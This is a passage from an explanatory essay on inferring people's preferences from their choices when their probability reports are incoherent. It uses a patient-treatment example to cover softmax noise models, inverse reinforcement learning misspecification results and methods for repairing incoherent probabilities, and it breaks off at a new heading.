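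Among 501 American adults, 44% made choices consistent with maximising some utility function over the pairs of payments, but only 1.8% made choices consistent with maximising expected utility under any set of probabilities. For most of the 44%, an analyst could not separate beliefs about the stock from a utility for money, and so could not predict what they would do if their beliefs changed.

A few careless choices would be enough to fail either test, so Echenique and colleagues also measured how badly people failed. Reducing the budgets by about 3% on average would have removed the inconsistencies with utility maximisation. The choices would fit expected utility only if people had misjudged relative prices, with the size of the misjudgment varying between choices by a factor of up to 2.6 on average. Even this test of expected utility may be a little too strict, since it counts anyone who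 enjoys risk as a failure.

Some participants seemed to misjudge the events themselves. In two consecutive questions with the same exchange rate, one account paid out if the stock rose sharply, and in the second question it also paid out if the stock stayed about level. About 40% of the American adults put fewer tokens in that account in the second question, and 22% put in at least six fewer. They may have had non-monotonic beliefs, which Elliott's theorem allows, or they may just have been inattentive.

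Using a coin might not solve the problem. Echenique and colleagues mention earlier surveys in which people made similar choices with known probabilities, and only five of more than 3,000 participants fit expected utility exactly. But most people respond to incentives roughly as the theory predicts. In a laboratory version of the stock task with 127 students, 92% tended to buy less of a payment when it became more expensive. Elliott's method might therefore give a useful estimate of someone's utilities, but probably not an exact one.

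### Gambles for the patient

To measure u by Elliott's method, the analyst would first check that the patient treats heads and tails as equally likely. The patient would imagine a gamble that gives them the health that follows a successful treatment if a coin lands heads, and the health that follows a failed one if it lands tails. They should be indifferent between this gamble and the same gamble with heads and tails swapped.

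The analyst would then ask the patient to choose between coin gambles and their present condition. After each choice, the patient would name a state of health that is exactly as good as the gamble, for use in later questions. Call these states A, B and C. With success at 1 and failure at 0, a patient whose u is 0.6 would answer as follows:

| Coin gamble | Expected utility | The patient's choice | What the analyst learns |
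|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure (as good as A) | 0.5 | Present condition | u ≥ 0.5 |
| Success or A (as good as B) | 0.75 | Gamble | u ≤ 0.75 |
| B or A (as good as C) | 0.625 | Gamble | u ≤ 0.625 |
| C or A | 0.5625 | Present condition | u ≥ 0.5625 |

The questions in the table use only even chances. Tossing the coin twice and offering success only if it lands heads both times may seem simpler, but someone with incoherent beliefs might not treat two heads in a row as a 25% chance.

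These four answers place u between 0.5625 and 0.625 without using either of the patient's reports. The analyst could predict that the patient would accept the second treatment, which has a 65% chance of success, whereas the report of 70% implied a refusal. The patient could also name a state of health exactly as good as the original treatment. If further coin gambles gave that state a utility of 0.55, the patient's decision weight for success would be 0.55.

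The estimate would be wrong if the patient disliked risk itself. If they gave the better result of any coin toss a weight of only 0.4, the first gamble would be worth 0.4 to them. With a u of 0.45, they would keep their present condition, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that u was at least 0.5. Swapping heads and tails would not expose the mistake, because the patient would give the better result a weight of 0.4 either way. A patient who refused on principle to gamble with their health would choose their present condition every time, and the analyst would conclude that u was close to 1 even if the patient was miserable.

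## What goes wrong when belief errors are treated as random noise?

If a person's beliefs are mistaken in a consistent direction, an analyst who treats the mistakes as random noise will misjudge what the person wants, and more data will make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Mistakes that vary from one occasion to the next usually do less harm. Few analysts can take a patient through a series of coin gambles, so most rely on ordinary choices and a noisy-rational model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The model allows for erratic choices but doesn't represent mistaken beliefs separately, so any mistake ends up in either the noise or the estimated utilities.

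### Two routes to the same formula

Most noisy-rational models use the softmax formula, which economists and machine-learning researchers justify differently. Rawat and Rust trace the economists' justification to McFadden's 1973 work, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. In this account, a person values each option at its expected utility plus a shock that the analyst can't see. For example, a patient might refuse treatment one week because nobody can drive them to the hospital. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (similar to a bell curve, but with a longer tail on one side), the person's choices follow the softmax formula, and σ is the typical size of the shocks.

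In machine learning, the formula comes from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. If π(a) is the probability of choosing option a, the entropy is H = −Σ π(a) log π(a). It is zero when the choice is certain and highest when every option is equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) built a model in which the person wants both reward and entropy, and so maximises

Σ π(a) × EU(a) + σH

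In the solution, log π(a) equals EU(a)/σ plus a constant, which is the softmax formula again. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a more natural reason for the entropy. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by some average amount. Of all the choice probabilities consistent with this, softmax has the highest entropy and so adds the fewest further assumptions. σ increases with the size of the shortfall.

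The formula is also popular for practical reasons. A model without noise predicts that everyone in the same position will make the same choice, which real data almost always contradict. Softmax gives every option some probability of being chosen and needs only one extra parameter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to learn from comparisons between pairs of options, is a special case of softmax.

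Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls softmax the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from axioms. The main axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the relative chance of choosing A over B does not depend on what else is available. Pitis intends the axiom as advice for designing artificial agents and accepts that it fails when options are similar. Suppose a patient accepts a treatment half the time, and a second hospital then offers the same treatment. Softmax predicts the refusal rate falls from a half to a third, although the patient has learned nothing new. Mistaken beliefs make options similar in this way, because a patient who is too pessimistic about the treatment undervalues it at both hospitals.

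### How a mistaken belief changes the estimate

Suppose many patients give the same answers as ours (70% for success and 50% for failure), assign the same utility u to their present condition, and decline the treatment 70% of the time. The analyst assumes that σ is 0.1. (Machine-learning papers usually quote the inverse, which is 10.) The log of the odds of refusal, (u − p)/σ, is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so u must be 0.1 × 0.847, or about 0.085, higher than p, the chance of success on which the patients acted. The estimate of u therefore depends on which p the analyst chooses, and so does the prediction for a second treatment that everyone agrees has a 65% chance of success:

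| Value of p | Estimate of u | Predicted share accepting the second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (the success report) | 0.785 | 21% |
| 0.583 (the success report divided by the sum of both) | 0.668 | 45% |
| 0.50 (one minus the failure report) | 0.585 | 66% |

All three versions fit the 70% refusal rate perfectly.

The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose the analyst assumes p but the patients act on p + e. The log odds of refusal are then (u − p − e)/σ. The analyst multiplies by σ and adds p, which gives an estimate of

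p + (u − p − e) = u − e

The estimate is therefore wrong by −e. If patients are 10 percentage points too optimistic about the treatment, the analyst will underestimate the utility of their present condition by 0.1. The analyst will overstate how much optimists want a cure and understate how much pessimists want one.

More data would make the estimate more precise but leave it centred on u − e. With a 70% refusal rate, the standard error is about 0.022 for 100 patients and about 0.002 for 10,000. Offering other treatments would not reveal the mistake either if patients are equally optimistic about all of them, because their choices would match those of patients with accurate beliefs and a present condition worth u − e.

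The error is exactly −e only because success and failure are one unit of utility apart. In general, a mistaken belief changes the value of the treatment by e times the difference in utility between success and failure, so the same mistake matters more when the stakes are higher. The shocks in the economic model have the same typical size whatever the stakes, so one value of σ can't represent belief errors at both low and high stakes.

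### When the noise parameter is unknown

The analyst in this example knew σ, but choices determine only the ratio (u − p)/σ. A refusal rate of 70% fixes this ratio at 0.847, so u is 0.042 above p if σ is 0.05 and 0.169 above p if σ is 0.2. An analyst who doesn't know σ can conclude only that u is higher than p. Many researchers assume a value. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so, "following a common convention", and acknowledges that a wrong value may affect both the inferred rewards and how well a system performs when it uses them.

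An analyst can estimate σ as well as u by offering treatments with different known chances of success. If patients misjudge those chances, however, both estimates may be wrong. Suppose their decision weights are pulled towards 50%, as stated probabilities often are, so that they treat a chance of p as 0.8p + 0.1. An analyst who assumes that they use the true chances will get

- a noise parameter of σ/0.8, which is 25% too high
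- a utility of (u − 0.1)/0.8 for the present condition.

If u is really 0.9, the estimate is 1, and the patients seem to find their present condition as good as a cure. If u is 0.3, the estimate is 0.25. The estimate is correct only at u = 0.5. Part of the belief error is counted as noise, and the rest as a preference the patients don't have. The model would still fit the choices perfectly, so the analyst would have no reason to suspect the noise estimate or the inferred preference.

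### Errors that vary and errors that persist

Even when belief errors average to zero, they can distort the estimate of u, because the softmax curve is not a straight line. Suppose u is 0.8 and the true chance of success is 0.6, but patients act on 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half. They refuse 95% of the time at 0.5 and 73% of the time at 0.7, or 84% overall. An analyst who assumes p = 0.6 and σ = 0.1 will estimate u at 0.767. If the two beliefs are 0.4 and 0.8, the estimate falls to 0.705. The estimates are too low because patients already refuse most of the time, so pessimism raises their refusal rate less than optimism lowers it.

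This problem is easier to fix than a consistent error. If patients are equally likely to be too optimistic or too pessimistic by the same amount, they still refuse exactly half the time when the true chance of success equals u. The analyst can look for that point by offering treatments with different chances of success. Unlike a consistent error, random errors don't move the point. They make the refusal rate change more gradually around it, which raises the estimate of σ.

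In many accounts of probability judgment, such as the Bayesian sampler, people's estimates vary randomly and are also biased towards 50%. Averaging over many choices reduces the effect of the random variation but not the bias.

Errors caused by wording are especially likely to persist, because everyone who reads the same leaflet may make the same mistake. Suppose u is 0.65 for all patients and the treatment succeeds 60% of the time. One clinic's leaflet describes failure in a single word, and its patients act as if the chance of success were 70%. Another clinic's leaflet lists infection, relapse and a second operation, and its patients act as if the chance were 50%. The first clinic's patients will refuse treatment 38% of the time and the second's 82%. An analyst who assumes a belief of 60% at both clinics will estimate u at 0.55 for the first and 0.75 for the second, and may look for reasons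 why the second clinic's patients mind their illness less. Data from one clinic, even on ten thousand patients, would not show how a different leaflet would affect their choices.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained language models on comparisons between a correct answer and one that reflected a common bias, and made the biased answer win three times out of four. With every fixed noise parameter they tried, the trained model correctly answered only about 1.7% of the questions in the larger of their two datasets. The softmax formula predicts this result, because an answer that wins 75% of comparisons must have the higher reward, and changing σ only changes how much higher.

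The results were much better when the noise parameter varied. Horter and colleagues had another language model judge whether each preference looked biased, and gave less weight to those that did. The share of correct answers rose to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for a model with no such training. But the improvement came from the judge's information about which answers were biased, and there was almost none for types of bias that the judge could barely recognise. The biased preferences were also simulated, so the experiment does not show how often real people's errors are this one-sided.

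### Can a small mistake in the model cause a large error?

In the patient example, a small mistake about beliefs causes an equally small error in u, but this isn't guaranteed in more complicated problems. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a model of a person can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very wrong reward function. They consider problems with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one.

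The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, the person might be very likely to turn the wheel by 10.32 degrees but very unlikely to turn it by 10.31 or 10.33. Such narrow spikes in probability hardly affect the overall difference between the person and the model, but the analyst sees only actions on the spikes. Hong and colleagues doubt that real people behave like this, and it does seem far-fetched.

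They also prove a more reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option increases, a person who has come to prefer it must not switch back to another. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not choose vanilla because chocolate has got better. If both the person and the model meet the condition, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

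where D measures the average difference between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, and c measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. A better model therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error. However, the bound is on the *squared* error, so halving D reduces the maximum error itself by only about 30%.

Hong and colleagues show that when people have false beliefs about the effects of their actions, D is at most proportional to the error in those beliefs, but the constant can be very large. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, moving 10 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another gives an upper limit of 80, although D could never be much more than 20 in such a problem. The result shows that D falls to zero as beliefs become accurate, but it doesn't show that a 10-point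 error is harmless. It also assumes that the false beliefs are coherent.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that the damage is often moderate. In one, simulated people moving around a grid underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction. They headed for a distant goal when a safer reward was nearby, which could look like an unusually strong desire for the goal. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily as the model differed more from the person. The same pattern appeared in data from 10 people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft and tended not to allow enough for gravity. But the researchers improved their model of the players by mixing in more and more of a policy trained to imitate them, and they used that same policy as the standard for the players' true behaviour. Researchers who lack such a standard may not improve their models so smoothly.

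### Why other results are more pessimistic

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all ways of behaving in the same order. They prove that if the analyst is even slightly wrong about the transition probabilities the person acts on, the analyst cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. At that distance, the two have little to do with each other. This result holds for softmax and almost any other sensible model of behavior.

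The treatment example helps explain why. If the chance of success is 50%, a treatment is worth 0.5 both to a patient who values success at 1 and failure at 0, and to a patient who values success at 101 and failure at −100. An analyst who correctly puts the chance at 50% can mistake one patient for the other without harm, because both value the treatment equally. But at a chance of 51%, the treatment is worth 0.51 to the first patient and 2.51 to the second. When the possible rewards are unlimited, even a tiny difference in probability matters this much for some pair of patients.

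The treatment example rules out the second patient by setting success at 1 and failure at 0 in advance. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still one of those allowed. Their theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a very flexible reward function, but a weaker objection to estimating a single number such as u.

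They also prove that a tiny change in a person's observed behaviour can lead to a large error, even when the analyst is right about the probabilities. Suppose σ is 0.1. A patient whose u is 0.001 above p refuses 50.25% of the time, and one whose u is 0.001 below p refuses 49.75% of the time. The two patients rank the options in opposite orders but behave almost identically. Confusing them would do little harm in that decision, however, since neither has much to lose from the wrong choice.

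Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues partly about what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the parameters of two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still rank everything in opposite orders. Their own measure avoids this problem but ignores how much the person cares about the difference. If an assistant were choosing a treatment, we would want to know how much worse off the patient would be if it relied on the inferred reward.

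Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to answering that question. They study a system that watches an expert in several environments and then acts on the reward it infers. The system's loss is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the system sees more demonstrations, and the other is the loss from the expert's own mistakes. They write that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias", which matches the error of −e in the patient example. If the only mistake is a wrong noise parameter, their limit on the expert's loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so the limit for a 20% mismatch is a quarter of the limit for a 40% one.

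The result holds only if a single reward function, close to the true one, would explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. Patients who overestimate all treatments by the same amount meet this condition, since they act as if u were slightly lower. But patients whose beliefs depend on the leaflet may not, because their choices would imply a different u at each clinic. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bounds the error when the model is wrong, but it is mainly about how many demonstrations a system needs to imitate an expert.

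### When the noisy-rational model is good enough

The softmax model is easier to defend if the analyst only needs to know which option is best. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that softmax identifies the best behaviour even if it gets the exact choice frequencies wrong, as long as the person chooses the best action in each situation more often than any other. If the analyst wants to rank all possible ways of behaving, the model can be wrong only about the amount of noise.

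For the patient, a belief error is therefore harmless if it is smaller than the gap between u and p. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.6 and patients act on 0.7. If u is 0.8, they will still refuse most of the time, and the analyst will correctly conclude that their present condition is better for them than the treatment. If u is 0.65, they will accept 62% of the time, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the treatment is better. Small belief errors matter most in close decisions, which are also where an assistant would be most useful.

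Knowing which option is best under one set of probabilities may not help when the probabilities change. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can then guarantee the right ranking, even if the model of the person is correct.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. That is true, but it matters only if the other failures are large enough to change the answer. The noisy-rational model is probably adequate when people have a lot of experience, the options clearly differ in value, and the analyst wants a ranking. None of these conditions obviously holds for a patient who gives incoherent odds for an unfamiliar treatment.

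### Response error in measuring utility

Economists and operations researchers often measure utility by asking people to choose between lotteries with stated probabilities, but people don't always give the same answer when asked again. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that choices between risky options are consistent about 75–85% of the time. If every choice were equally difficult, this would mean people pick the option they really prefer about 85–92% of the time.

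Chen and Liu estimate a person's utility for money together with the size of the person's response errors. They assume no particular formula for utility, only that more money is always better, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last, and that utility never rises too steeply. Choices alone determine only utility divided by the noise parameter, so Chen and Liu separate the two by fixing the utility of the smallest amount at 0 and the largest at 1. They prove that, with suitable lotteries, the estimate approaches the person's true utility function as the number of choices grows, and they test the method on a simulated person.

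The proof assumes that people take the stated probabilities at face value and that their errors do not depend on the lottery. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount but treats a 10% chance as 18%. They will be indifferent between $18 and a 10% chance of $100. If $100 has a utility of 1, an analyst who uses the stated 10% should conclude that $18 has a utility of only 0.10. But Chen and Liu's assumption about extra dollars requires it to be at least 0.18. The method can't represent this person correctly, so it would have to treat at least some of the mismatch as response error.

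Asking the same question again helps to estimate σ, because it shows how much a person's answers vary, but it would not expose the problem. Someone who treats 10% as 18% every time may answer with perfect consistency, which an analyst could easily mistake for accuracy.

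## Can incoherent reports be corrected before they are used?

An analyst can always turn incoherent reports into coherent probabilities, but no calculation on the reports alone can show which probability the person acted on. Common repairs turn the patient's reports of 70% and 50% into a chance of success between 0.58 and 0.65. Some repairs provably make a forecast more accurate whatever the outcome. This gives the patient a good reason to adopt the repaired number, but it is much weaker evidence that the patient was already using that number when they refused.

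### Why raw reports cannot go into the formula

With the raw reports in the formula, adding 1 to every utility moves the lower bound on u, the utility of the patient's present condition, from 0.7 to 0.9. The same kind of shift happens with any weights that do not add up to 1. Suppose a person gives the outcomes of an option weights wᵢ with total W, and refuses it for a certain outcome worth u. Then

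u ≥ Σ wᵢUᵢ

Adding a constant k to every utility turns this into u + k ≥ Σ wᵢUᵢ + Wk, or

u ≥ Σ wᵢUᵢ + (W − 1)k

The last term disappears only if W is 1. For the patient, W is 1.2 and the bound is 0.7 + 0.2k, so an analyst could get any answer by choosing k. Setting k to −3.5 gives 0, and setting it to 2 gives 1.1, which would make the present condition better than a cure.

If the patient were choosing between two treatments and each pair of reports added up to 120%, the constant would cancel. We could then use the raw reports to rank the treatments without contradiction, but we still couldn't use them to locate u, because staying in the present condition involves no reports.

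### Finding nearby coherent probabilities

The simplest repair is to divide each report by the sum of the two, which gives 0.583 for success and 0.417 for failure. This keeps the ratio between the reports, so it is correct if the patient inflated both by the same factor.

Least squares looks for the coherent pair closest to the reports. It chooses the p that minimises

(p − 0.7)² + (1 − p − 0.5)²

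The answer is 0.6, which lowers each report by 0.1. Pettigrew (2017) shows in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* that least squares changes every number by the same amount when the events are exclusive and cover all possibilities. Dividing by the sum also finds the nearest coherent point, but it measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The choice can matter a lot. Pettigrew imagines a flu expert who assigns probability 0.5 to a pandemic in a certain year and 0.1 to no pandemic. Least squares raises the 0.5 to 0.7, while dividing by the sum raises it to 0.83. The least-squares result also depends on how many outcomes the question lists separately. Suppose the patient had given 70% for success, 20% for infection, 20% for relapse and 10% for a second operation, knowing that exactly one of these would happen. The total is still 120%, but least squares now takes only 5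 percentage points off each answer, leaving success at 65%.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) compares other measures of distance. For an event and its opposite, using one of them amounts to averaging the log odds of the event implied by each report. This gives the patient a 0.604 chance of success, hardly different from least squares, but it gives extreme reports more influence. If someone reported 95% for an event and 30% for its opposite, it would give the event a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.825 from least squares and 0.76 from dividing by the sum.

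An analyst who trusts one report more can also give it more weight. Hess and Levine prove that if each report is a proportion from independent cases, the most likely coherent probabilities come from weighting each report by its number of cases. If the patient based the 70% on 30 remembered cases and the 50% on 10 others, then 21 + 5 = 26 of the 40 cases were successes, which gives p = 0.65. But the analyst seldom knows how much information each answer is based on, and could get any p from 0.5 to 0.7 by varying the weights.

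| Repair | Chance of success | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | 0.583 | The patient inflated both reports by the same factor |
| Least squares | 0.600 | Both reports have errors of the same typical size |
| Average the log odds | 0.604 | The errors are the same size on the log-odds scale |
| Least squares, with triple weight on the success report | 0.650 | The success report is more reliable |

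Dividing by the sum is not enough when reports break several rules at once. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) gives an example in which one author estimated how another would die. The estimates were 33% for heart failure, 27% for cancer, 23% for any other disease and 12% for unnatural causes, which add up to 95%. Asked to assume a natural death, the same author gave 41% for heart failure, 31% for cancer and 28% for other diseases. The ratio of heart failure to cancer should be the same in both sets, but it is 1.22 in the first and 1.32 in the second, and dividing the first set by 0.95 changes neither ratio. Least squares can adjust all seven numbers together.

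Lindley and colleagues compare correcting incoherent probabilities to surveying. A surveyor's measured angles and distances rarely fit the laws of geometry, so the surveyor adjusts them until they do. In their "internal" approach, the analyst assumes that the person has coherent probabilities that the questioning distorts, and tries to recover them. In the "external" approach, an observer treats the reports as evidence and updates their own probabilities for the events. A doctor could use the external approach to judge from a patient's reports whether a treatment will work. Inferring what the patient wants requires the internal approach, which works only if the patient had coherent probabilities to begin with.

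### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better however events turn out. No other forecast can do this to a coherent one. Their result covers scoring rules that are continuous and "proper", which means that people minimise their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. The best-known example charges (1 − x)² if an event happens and x² if it doesn't, where x is the reported probability. Adding up the penalties for the patient's two reports gives:

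| Forecast for success and failure | Penalty if the treatment succeeds | Penalty if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (raw) | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (least squares) | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.583 and 0.417 (divided by the sum) | 0.347 | 0.681 |

Least squares improves the score by 0.02 whether the treatment succeeds or fails. Dividing by the sum makes the score slightly worse if the treatment succeeds, but would be certain to improve it under a different proper rule. Each proper rule has its own measure of distance, and moving to the nearest coherent forecast by that measure guarantees a better score. Under the squared penalty, least squares is not the only correction that works, since any coherent forecast with a chance of success between about 0.588 and 0.608 beats the raw reports in both cases.

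The proof is geometric. We plot the two reports as one point, with success at (1, 0), failure at (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts on the straight line between them. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both ends.

This works only if the scoring rule is proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the least-squares repair would leave the patient's score unchanged at 0.8 after a success and 1.2 after a failure, and no coherent forecast would do better in both cases. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines which conditions the theorem needs.

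Real forecasts improve by more than this small example suggests. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues repaired the forecasts of 160 people in five groups, including business students predicting stock prices and Houston homeowners predicting the local property market. Each person had judged 34 events, many of them combinations such as "A and not B". The average squared penalty fell in every group, as the theorem predicts. In every group, the repair also widened the gap between the average probability given to events that happened and the average given to events that didn't. Among the homeowners, this gap grew from 13 to 21 percentage points. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, so the repair probably recovered some real information.

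But a better forecast of the treatment's result is not necessarily a better estimate of what the patient believed. The proof helps somewhat, because the repaired point is closer than the original reports to *every* coherent point, including the patient's own belief if that was coherent. However, the guarantee applies to the total squared error in both reports, and the bound on u uses only one number. If the patient believed the chance of success was 70%, the success report was exactly right, and least squares makes it wrong by 0.1. The total error still falls, because the failure report is now 0.1 too high instead of 0.2.

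If the patient acted on incoherent decision weights, repairing the reported numbers is not guaranteed to bring them closer to those weights. For example, if the patient used 0.7 when thinking about success and 0.5 when thinking about failure, the repaired numbers are further from those weights than the raw ones are. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) uses similar projections to improve machine-learning models. Its basic guarantees also assume a coherent target, though it considers targets that are only close to coherent as well.

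Pettigrew's repairs are for people whose degrees of belief really are incoherent, not for people who only look incoherent because of how someone measured their beliefs. For people who really are incoherent, a repair is advice about what to believe from now on. If the patient adopts the repaired value of 0.6, it may well explain their next decision, but it can't explain an earlier refusal.

### Modelling how beliefs become answers

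A repair uses only the reports and a rule for changing them. A statistical correction also models how people turn beliefs into percentages. In the simplest version, each report is the underlying probability plus a bias, and random error is zero:

- 0.7 = p + b₁
- 0.5 = (1 − p) + b₂

These two equations have three unknowns. If the biases are equal, both are 0.1 and p is 0.6. If only the question about failure produced a bias, p is 0.7, and if only the question about success did, p is 0.5. The analyst needs other information to choose among these values of p.

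Comerford (2021), in *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism*, corrects reports using data from other respondents and official life tables. The English Longitudinal Study of Ageing asks people aged 50 and over for their chance of living to an age 11 to 15 years ahead. In Comerford's model, a report is a belief plus random noise plus a bias that depends on how high or low the belief is. English respondents seem reluctant to use the ends of the scale, so the gap between 1% and 6% may represent a bigger difference in belief than the gap between 40% and 45%.

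This kind of bias can look like a difference in beliefs. Respondents of both sexes understated high chances, and women, who live longer, are more likely than men to reach 80. Women therefore seemed about four percentage points more pessimistic than men when their reports were compared with the life tables. The gap almost vanished when Comerford compared men and women with the same life-table chance. An analyst who took the reports at face value might have wrongly inferred that women who save for old age are unusually patient, since patience would explain why they save despite their apparent pessimism.

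Comerford also tested whether corrected reports predict deaths better. Among 12,466 people who answered in 2010–2011, the raw percentages gave a pseudo R-squared (a measure of how well a model fits) of 2.8%. Adding each person's rank among those asked about the same target age raised it to 6.2%. When the model also included age, sex, ethnicity and home ownership, adding the ranks raised it only from 6.6% to 7.3%. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that a person's percentage and rank together indicate which target age the question used, and therefore roughly how old the person is. Comerford also counted everyone missing from the survey in 2016–2017 as dead, though some may have just stopped taking part.

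The harder question for preference inference is whether the bias is in the report or the belief. If the patient believed the chance of success was 80% but said 70% to avoid sounding too sure, the analyst should undo the bias. If the belief itself was too cautious, the patient acted on it, and undoing the bias would introduce an error. Comparing reports with life tables and deaths can't distinguish the two cases, and Comerford accepts that some of the improved prediction may come from correcting beliefs.

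A correction that works in one population may not work in another. In a survey of 14 European countries and Israel that Comerford analysed, 25% of Irish respondents but only 5% of Czechs said they were 100% sure to reach the target age.

Economists often build a correction into the model of choice. Koşar and O'Dea point out that answers pile up at 0%, 50% and 100%, which hardly any model of behaviour would predict, so a model that ignores the pile-up is misspecified. Gan and colleagues corrected for such answers by estimating a survival curve for each person, then used the curves in a model of how people spend their wealth and leave bequests. The model fit people's behaviour better than one that used life tables. This result is more relevant than the evidence on mortality because it concerns choices, but it compares the corrected reports with life tables, not with the uncorrected reports.

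Bonhomme and Denis (2023), in *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, similarly fit a curve with only a few parameters to people's rough answers about future income before using it to explain their spending. The fitted curve is coherent by construction, even when the answers are not. For events that either happen or don't, they recommend using the reported probabilities directly, which doesn't help when a patient has reported two conflicting probabilities.

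Even purely random reporting errors make beliefs seem less influential than they are. If the errors vary across patients as much as the beliefs do, a regression of choices on reports will roughly halve the estimated effect of beliefs. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2020), in *Rationalizing Rational Expectations*, show that the usual regression test of rational expectations fails if beliefs are measured with any error. Their own test allows a limited amount of error by comparing the overall distribution of beliefs with that of outcomes. But for an event such as a cure, it only compares the average belief with the success rate, so it provides no information about any individual patient.

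### Asking more than once

Errors in repeated answers are usually correlated, as Lindley and colleagues note, because people remember what they thought and said before. This limits how much random error averaging can remove. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four answers reduces the error variance by only 37.5%, and no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than half. Stable answers can also be uninformative. Of 4,795 people in Comerford's data, 6.4% gave the same percentage in three successive surveys, even though the target age had gone up.

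Lindley and colleagues suggest estimating the same probability in more than one way. For example, the patient might put the chance of infection at 20%, and the chance of success at 30% with an infection and 70% without one. These answers imply an overall chance of success of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, which the analyst can combine with the direct reports. But if the patient had never thought about infection before, the 62% measures a belief that the question created.

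### Questions that force answers to add up

Survey designers can also make incoherent answers impossible, as the ball task in the Dutch survey did. A patient with 20 balls to divide between a box for success and a box for failure might divide them 14 and 6, 12 and 8, or 10 and 10, and each division would look coherent. The patient has then repaired the conflict using a rule that the analyst can't see. This may be better than a repair by the analyst, since the patient knows which of the two answers was a guess, but the analyst can no longer tell that there was a conflict.

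Probabilities that add up to 100% are weak evidence of coherent beliefs, even when nobody requires that total. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, notes that people's numbers for two opposite events commonly add up to 100%. But when participants described their certainty in words, greater certainty about one event did not always come with less certainty about the other. People may know that the two percentages should total 100 and work out the second from the first.

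McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues (2001) asked people for their confidence in general-knowledge statements one at a time, and then again in pairs, telling them that exactly one statement in each pair was true. This information changed people's confidence, but not in the way probability theory requires given their first answers. An analyst therefore can't assume that an answer given under such a constraint is just the coherent version of what the person would have said without it.

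An analyst could test whether the balls produce coherent beliefs by varying the boxes. Half the patients would get one box for failure, and the other half would get separate boxes for infection, relapse and a second operation. If the second group put fewer balls in the success box, the wording would still be affecting their answers, even though every patient's total was 100%.

Comerford prefers to change the question, and reports that people give less biased answers when asked how many out of 100 people just like them will reach a given age. This wording might also help the patient, unless they think their own case is unusual.

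The timing of the exercise may matter more than its format. A patient who divides the balls before deciding may settle on a single belief and then act on it, so the exercise could make the belief coherent as well as the report. If the patient has already refused, the exercise can only make the report more coherent, and the patient may not have held the reported belief when refusing.

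## How much can be concluded from bounds instead of point estimates?

Bounds support fewer conclusions than a single repaired probability, but those conclusions hold for every belief the analyst has allowed. For the patient who reported a 70% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, a cautious bound puts u, the utility of their present condition, at 0.45 or more. The analyst can therefore predict that the patient would refuse a treatment with an agreed 40% chance of success, but can't predict their response to one with a 65% chance.

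Economists call this approach partial identification. The analyst takes every value of p (the chance of success on which the patient acted) that is consistent with the reports and works out which utilities would fit the patient's choice at each value. Together, these utilities form the identified set. Unlike a margin of error, this set would not shrink however many identical refusals the analyst observed. The analyst would also need a further assumption to treat the middle of the set as more likely than its ends.

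### Turning answers into intervals

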